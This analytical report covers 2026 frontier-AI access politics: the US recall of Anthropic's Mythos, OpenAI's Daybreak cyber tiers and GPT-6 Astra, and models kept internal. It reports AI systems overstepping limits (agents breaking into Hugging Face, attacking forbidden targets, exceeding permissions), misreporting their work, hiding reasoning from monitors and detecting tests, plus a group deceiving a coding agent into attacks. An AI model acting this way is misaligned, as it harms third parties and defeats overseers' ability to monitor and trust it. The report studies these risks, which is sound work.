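The administration argued that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw a dangerous product. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the government had asked the company to do one or the other and that it had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". He also used Anthropic's own warnings against it, recalling on a podcast quoted by AsiaOne that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

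Officials had some reason to fear foreign misuse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But the group had deceived the agent by pretending to test defences, and a nationality rule would have stopped the group only if its members had disclosed their nationality.

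Anthropic replied that the reported method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no company can yet build a model that nobody can trick, so withdrawing models whenever someone finds a narrow method would halt releases across the industry. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, two days before the directive, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

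The severity of the bypass is hard to judge from outside because the government's letter gave no evidence and most of the public information comes from Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of the research, said that almost nobody in his field thought the action had a factual basis. He also works for an AI security company, and that industry wanted the model back.

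Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new controls. The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against that explanation, since it shows that officials were worried about more than one company's models. But the government made only a request to OpenAI, before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after hundreds of millions of people had gained access. This may be partly because OpenAI agreed to a limit and, according to the administration, Anthropic did not.

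OpenAI accepted the limited preview but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government approval of this kind should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them. The company expected cooperation to be the quickest way to a wide release. OpenAI's objection to government approval has merit, but it applies equally to the limits the company set on its own cyber models, because defenders lack the tools whether a company or an official denied them access.

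### Government control and concentration of power

A government, unlike users or competitors, can give an AI company orders. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic within hours and obtained commitments about its future models. Anyone who thinks companies are poor judges of their own products has reason to want governments to have this power.

A government can abuse that power too, and few rules limited it in June. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that officials were choosing users company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the executive order gives outsiders no rights they could enforce in court. An informal request may be harder to challenge than a formal order. The Commerce directive drew a lawsuit within 11 days, but a company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview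 would have struggled to find a legal decision to challenge, because OpenAI had agreed to the limit.

That agreement may not have been entirely voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued after the directive that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose best products the government could switch off. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials new models to test before release and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses. A shared scale would address one fault of the June directive, which did not state how serious a weakness must be before a company has to withdraw a model.

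By mid-July, the government was reportedly choosing users regularly. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme, through a scheme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources said the administration was dictating access.

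If those sources are right, an organisation needs approval from both a company and the government. If a company would accept 60% of applicants and officials would approve 70% of those, only 42% would get access. The government's veto can stop a company from giving a dangerous model to the wrong user, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the company has unfairly rejected. The framework also gives the government early access to the strongest hacking models. The NSA, which decides which models qualify, breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. This is close to the concentration of power that supporters of broad distribution fear, with the power shared between a state and a few companies.

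Rozenshtein concludes Congress should set the standards and the procedure. A law could keep the government's power to stop a release but limit how it is used, for example by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal for users as well as the developer. Some evidence would have to stay secret, but a judge or an independent panel could still examine it.

### Countries that depend on American models

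Foreign users have no say in American elections and less protection under American law. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable and Mythos without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They call the United States and China "producer states" and almost all other countries "dependent states". They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a producer state can withdraw it in days.

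Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the label, because Americans lost the models too and the effect on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool available. That account fits the shutdown but not the partial return, because the approved American organisations had Mythos 5 again from 26 June while foreign companies had to wait for the controls to end. Foreign users, such as a hospital in Lyon, also have to plan for what the US government can do, whatever it intended in June.

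Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries could solve this problem by building a national model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, and the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A country that matched the leaders' spending today would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much three years from now to keep up.

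They recommend combining several more modest measures. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, train and keep skilled people, and run models on their own hardware. Running models locally usually means using open weights, which no foreign government can switch off once a country has downloaded them. The drawback is weaker performance. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller gap.

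Woodward and Rogoyski also warned in August that relying on open weights is politically risky, two months before China proposed its export licences. They add that losing access to a frontier model is still mostly a future danger, because most successful attacks exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without anyone's permission.

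## OpenAI's cyber models and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing". On the Core Memory podcast, he said that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear was probably the most effective way to justify that. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". He conceded part of the case for restriction, saying there would be "legitimate safety concerns".

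Altman's complaint about marketing was only partly fair, because the AI Security Institute's tests had already provided some evidence for Anthropic's warning. The $100 million in his joke matches the value of the free credits Anthropic had promised its partners. His complaint that Anthropic picked its customers was more justified, and OpenAI claimed to have a fairer method.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

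OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who proved their identity through an automated check could use a model that refused fewer security questions, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), this version refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

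OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for admission and planned to automate the decisions over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and was not yet offering the model to US government agencies.

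In May OpenAI described three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with an engineer who wants to check that a patch for a published flaw works, which requires a demonstration of the attack. The ordinary model refuses to write one and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the engineer then asks for an attack on a live internet address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack tool. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

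By August OpenAI was offering this access through a programme called Daybreak, which had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, the same model with Blue access 2%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%.

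Blue makes so little difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses most of these requests even without the filters. The test covers only the riskiest work, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with everyday tasks such as reviewing code. But it shows that most of the advanced capability is in the upper tier.

Verifying identity lets OpenAI hold users responsible and cut off those who break its rules. Verification doesn't show whether a user has permission to attack a particular live address, so OpenAI also monitors use, restricts what each customer may do and requires legal attestations. To prevent criminals from stealing vetted accounts, OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to adopt physical security keys from September.

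### How the scheme compares with Project Glasswing

Anthropic admitted about 50 organisations to Project Glasswing in April and had about 200 by June, while OpenAI planned to give trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Comparing these numbers overstates the difference, because one Glasswing member, such as Microsoft, may have more security staff than hundreds of small teams, and OpenAI's total includes people with only the lowest level of access. OpenAI did not give a number for the top tier in its April and August announcements.

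In April, anybody could apply to OpenAI's scheme, whereas Anthropic chose most of its partners. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at all, while anyone could use GPT-5.4 for ordinary work and OpenAI vetted users only for extra permissions. OpenAI could be more open because its model was probably less dangerous. Even GPT-5.5, the successor to GPT-5.4, scored well below Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

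The differences then narrowed, as Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and later let security professionals apply for higher levels of access. By the autumn the two programmes differed mainly in breadth. Many companies benefit from both. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) named five companies that could build OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services: Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. All but Accenture were also known members of Glasswing.

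The number of people with access is also a poor measure of the protection a scheme provides because, as Glasswing had shown, repairs are the bottleneck. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) calculate the cost of each accepted repair by adding the costs of finding and checking suspected flaws, preparing repairs and having the software's maintainers review them, then dividing the total by the number of genuine flaws.

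Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000, and 200 of them describe real flaws. Checking each report takes two hours at $100 an hour, and each real flaw takes another eight hours to repair and review. The total is $370,000, or $1,850 per repair. Making the model free would reduce this only to $1,800 per repair. If the model still cost $10,000 but 400 of its reports described real flaws, the cost would fall to $1,325 per repair. A more accurate model for a few skilled teams may therefore do more good than a cheaper one for everybody. Giving thousands more people a tool that finds flaws can also overwhelm volunteer maintainers with reports.

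This supports Anthropic's choice to start with large software makers, which can repair their own products. But Pesoli and colleagues also warn that it isn't safe for defenders' costs, access and independence to depend on a few providers. Neither scheme addresses this risk, because both companies can still change the terms or remove a user.

### What "Critical" means

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected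 target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

A model can reach High by giving people meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion, or by writing working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. For example, a model that helps a skilled team break into one company might be High. A model would be Critical if it could break into many different well-protected systems on its own.

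A company can still sell a model labeled Critical, but the label requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI must prevent criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and must detect and stop harmful actions the model takes without being asked. In August it therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra does as an agent, that is, when it carries out tasks by itself.

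OpenAI's standard for release had become harder to check. In 2024, OpenAI required safeguards to reduce the risk to "Medium". In 2026, it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard with no specific risk level that outsiders could compare with results.

### The decision to sell Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57.2. Astra might have seen some answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer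 running it.

Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Organisations in Daybreak got access first, and most paying customers soon after. OpenAI limited use of the model for advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later. Anthropic had divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way.

The main evidence for a wide release was that Astra resisted misuse better than earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters, applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts and looks for abuse afterwards. It warned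 that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Astra's release gives some support to Altman's criticism of Anthropic, because OpenAI sold a stronger hacking model to the public with safeguards instead of withholding it. But OpenAI had five more months to develop those safeguards than Anthropic had in April. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate suggests that even in July a model's own training gave much weaker protection, so withholding Mythos Preview in April was reasonable.

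A sceptic could also accuse OpenAI of fear-based marketing, because it warned that its new model was critically dangerous two days before offering it for sale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* observed that the companies had swapped tones. On the day OpenAI issued its warning, Anthropic announced that its new versions would interrupt customers less, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's delays count against the idea that the warning was only publicity, since it could have issued the warning without them. It stopped some of its advanced training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

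Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI excluded ChatGPT users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan from Astra. The cost of running the model probably explains this better than the risk of hacking, although payment details make users easier to trace. OpenAI had defended its commercial products partly by arguing that free access serves its mission, an argument that did not apply to this release.

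### How well Astra stays within its limits

The second danger that OpenAI has to control is a model acting without permission. This became more urgent in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then gave models very difficult hacking exercises alongside tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

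A model that broke the rules 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 such tests, so a result of zero does not prove that the behaviour never happens. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. OpenAI's claim that Astra is its best-behaved model may hold for most tasks, but it did not hold in this simulation.

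OpenAI uses monitors to catch misconduct that training fails to prevent. They read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and can stop the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argues that this evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often overall. Even so, OpenAI released a more capable model whose misconduct would be harder to detect.

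### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose its actions accurately.

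According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Persistence is useful when an agent finds a broken link and searches for another source, but dangerous when the agent bypasses a password it has no right to bypass.

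Trusted access can't solve this problem, because it checks the user and the fault is in the model. Suppose a hospital's security team, whose members OpenAI has all verified, asks an agent to test a server the team has permission to test. The agent could still get stuck and break into the computer of a supplier that never agreed to take part. Trusted access could even increase the risk, since trusted users get models with fewer safeguards.

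Limiting the number of users would still reduce the number of accidents. If an agent exceeded its instructions once in every 10,000 tasks, a million tasks a day would produce about 100 incidents a day, while 10,000 would produce about one. A small trial could therefore make sense for a model with this fault, though it would help by reducing use rather than by selecting honest users. OpenAI would also need to run the trial where the agent could not reach other people's systems.

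The decision raises fewer doubts about favouritism than Glasswing or Daybreak does, because OpenAI did not give the model to selected customers while refusing it to their competitors. It is also harder to explain as a way of making money. OpenAI gave up a product that could have earned revenue the following month, just before its annual developer conference. It may have wanted to avoid the cost and embarrassment of another incident, but in that case the decision served both its commercial interest and the public's.

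### GPT-6.2 and the standard for release

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November without having released its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 as scrapped. After shelving it, OpenAI planned to investigate the fault and keep refining the underlying system, so some of that work may have gone into GPT-6.2. The new model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

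GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI again filters some security requests but applies fewer restrictions to vetted specialists. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), a Romanian news report, adds that the company is working to expand Daybreak.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the problems with GPT-6.1, which it shelved partly because the model reported poorly on its own work. The safety summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 performed about as well on most tests of whether it follows its users' intentions, but was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still report much more honestly than GPT-6.1 did, but outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge.

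The summary also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when researchers were testing it, and that it evaded monitoring better in some tests. Thezvi argues that unchanged scores suggest OpenAI is losing ground, since a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in real use. This makes a passing score less reassuring, though it does not prove that GPT-6.2 behaves worse with real users.

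### Testing the April principles

Five days after the podcast remarks appeared in the press, Altman published principles that allowed for future periods when OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". OpenAI had already reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users, but it could argue that this took nothing from the public, who kept GPT-5.4. OpenAI needs the trade-off clause to reconcile the principles with its decisions to withhold security functions from ordinary Astra users and GPT-6.1 Astra from all customers.

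If the clause had no conditions, OpenAI could never break its commitment to access, because releasing a model would count as empowerment and withholding one would count as resilience. A competitor could adopt the same wording and still satisfy it while selling its best models only to banks.

The best reply to this objection is that Altman added conditions. He wrote that OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits "with more evidence". Strictly, his promise of openness covers changes to the principles, not each release, but if a company makes exceptions without explaining them, nobody can tell whether its principles have changed. A restriction consistent with his text should therefore address a stated danger and loosen as the evidence improves.

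Most of the record on Astra meets that standard. OpenAI published its definition of Critical before it applied the label, and it took precautions when it could say only that the model might qualify. It then announced its conclusion, explained the limits and released most of the model once it thought the safeguards were strong enough. With GPT-6.1, it said what the fault was and withheld the model, even though that meant giving up a launch. The decision to release Astra while its reasoning was becoming harder to monitor meets the standard less well, because that uncertainty was a reason for more caution.

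The exclusion of free users from Astra is a clearer test of the commitment, because OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure and so can't justify it with the clause about resilience. OpenAI could argue that the model costs too much to give away and that cheaper versions will follow, and the lower price of GPT-6.2 is some evidence for this. OpenAI would have failed to meet the commitment if costs kept falling and people who can't pay still never got access to the strongest models.

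The commitment is hardest to test at the point when a restriction should end. The Preparedness Framework defines in advance what makes a model Critical, but in its September statement OpenAI did not give a date or test result at which it would open Astra's advanced security functions to more defenders. OpenAI could set a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat the safeguards, have an outside tester measure the actual rate, and publish its reasons if it kept the restriction after the model passed.

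## Models kept for internal use

A company that withholds a model from its customers can still have its staff use it to write code, run experiments, generate training data and build the next model. Companies use most frontier models internally before anyone else gets them. Anthropic's staff, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Some stronger models may now stay internal permanently.

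### Anthropic's Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and disclosed that it had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic's statement that "we do not currently have plans to release this model externally". The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

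On Anthropic's index of general ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) equates this to about a month of progress. The gap was larger on CoBench, a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had solved in their own work. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may mean little. If the larger gap is real, Model 2 is most useful for the work of an AI company, and tests of general ability understate what Anthropic gains from it.

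Thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up rivals. Anthropic's reply to Axios suggests an ordinary engineering decision, but outsiders can't rule out the other explanations. Anthropic had made the release of Mythos-level abilities conditional on better safeguards, but its explanation for Model 2 included no such condition, so outsiders can't tell when the reason for withholding it no longer applies.

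Before letting staff use Model 2 widely, Anthropic reviewed the risks and tried the model in parts of the company with better controls. Thezvi welcomes this review but notes that it was short and relied mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act harmfully against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Three of its models, including an unreleased one, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

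### OpenAI's mathematics model

While it is still developing a model, OpenAI tests it on unsolved research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an unreleased model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in geometry, in May 2026. In September the company claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

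On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

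Mathematicians can check these claims without the model, at least in principle. OpenAI translated some of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a translation. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the result is new or important.

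Mathematicians without access to the model can't ask it their own questions. OpenAI chose the problems, and it did not publish the prompts or name the model. A number theorist who needs one missing step for a proof can get it from the model only if OpenAI happened to include that step in its list. OpenAI offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, but this model was not among them.

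OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the panel wanted AI companies to publish results with full documentation, but also asked them to stop testing advanced problems on private models that scientists can't use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working to release the model but had not given a date.

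OpenAI gave the results away, and mathematical proofs earn little money directly. A company with an equally strong private model for designing drugs or materials could keep both the model and the results to itself.

### What employees told Axios

By late November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates there. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

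Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility began in training and included its own use of models, and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Axios printed them, neither company disputed the employees' account or confirmed its details.

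Company documents support parts of that account. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its permissions and reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than an earlier model. The claims that some models hide their reasoning entirely and may be impossible to control rest on anonymous testimony. With more than two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the story, but worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources does not show how common their view is. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted the public to hear from these employees directly. Testimony under oath would let lawmakers question them and compare their accounts with company records.

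Anthropic's reply is right about misuse by outside criminals, who can't use a model kept internal unless someone steals it. But the company's own agents may have access to its source code, training systems and safety research. Anthropic has warned that a model with this access could alter the results of safety research and so make later models more dangerous. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 20,000. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless, but an internal model can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

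### How private models could concentrate power

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that a company could use its own AI to speed up AI research and gain great power without outsiders noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers what a small group might do with that power. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. Forethought fears that a few leaders could replace them with AI systems that obey only those leaders.

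In this argument, a company uses a capability nobody else can use to speed up its research, which lets it build better models sooner. As its lead grows, competitors, governments and outside researchers become less able to understand or restrain it. The evidence is much better for the start of this sequence than for the rest.

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they have stronger private models. Whether those models make research much faster is less certain. In September Anthropic published figures showing that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work entirely on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

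These figures measure the AI's share of the work, and the company's overall speed can rise by much less than that share. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would be only about 35% faster. If AI made half of the work ten times faster, the whole process would be about 82% faster. Claude also helps with much of the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger, but people still have to do the slowest parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code became the main constraint at Anthropic once Claude began writing so much of it.

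Anthropic's threshold for concern is AI doubling the pace of progress. It treats this as an early warning of a much more extreme scenario, in which a year of automated research has the same effect as increasing the scale of AI development at least a thousandfold. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that it had still not reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

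METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also questioned Anthropic's evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the February report in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that rating based on the report's evidence alone, but it noted that more evidence had appeared since. It recommended that Anthropic survey more staff and ask them more precise questions about how they use the models.

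Evidence that private models make a company's lead grow is even harder to find. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, so their gains may partly cancel out between them while both move further ahead of universities, smaller companies and the public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. That investment could also widen a lead, but releasing a model would not remove the advantage it gives. A better test would measure the delay between each private model reaching a given level of ability and the public first getting an equally good model. If that delay kept growing over several generations of models, it would support the argument.

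Keeping a model internal weakens some outside checks. Customers, competitors and independent testers can examine a public model and publish what they find, but they usually learn only what the company tells them about an internal one. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for government tests before trusted partners receive a model, so it is unclear how that timetable would apply to a model that no partner receives. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, though the company voluntarily disclosed Model 2.

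Even a large and secret lead would not give a company political control because, as with Shevlane's handcuffs, having a tool does not give it the authority to use it. Forethought's scenario also requires leaders willing to abuse their position, and nothing in either company's record amounts to an attempt to seize power. But the danger remains even if today's executives have good intentions, because other people may run these companies later or a government may take control of the models. Anthropic acknowledges that rapid progress could "change power structures both within and between nations". Its example is an authoritarian government, but a company with the same lead would have some of the same advantages.

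### Sharing the benefits

Publishing a private model's results, as OpenAI did in mathematics, gives outsiders some of the model's benefit and little help in misusing it. But it does not make the model's use inside the company any safer, and the company still controls which questions the model answers and which answers the public sees.

Another proposal in the Axios report is to sell products built on a private model without giving customers the model itself. Anthropic already does this with Claude Security, its code-scanning product. A company could similarly sell a hospital an analysis of its patient records without letting staff use the underlying model for anything else. Selling only the products reduces misuse by customers and serves far more people than a list of published results. But the company can still use the full model in its own research, and the sales would help pay for a stronger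 one. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that testing and using these models internally would still carry risks.

### Letting outsiders see internal models

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, announced a plan to embed independent evaluators from several organisations in the company. The evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the research AI does. They could address both safety and power, because they might notice either a dangerous model or a rapidly growing private lead.

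But an evaluator who sees a problem may still be unable to stop it. The plan would protect the public much better if evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's permission and Anthropic could not dismiss them for doing so. Anthropic's existing arrangements show why a right to scrutiny may not be enough. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but Thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

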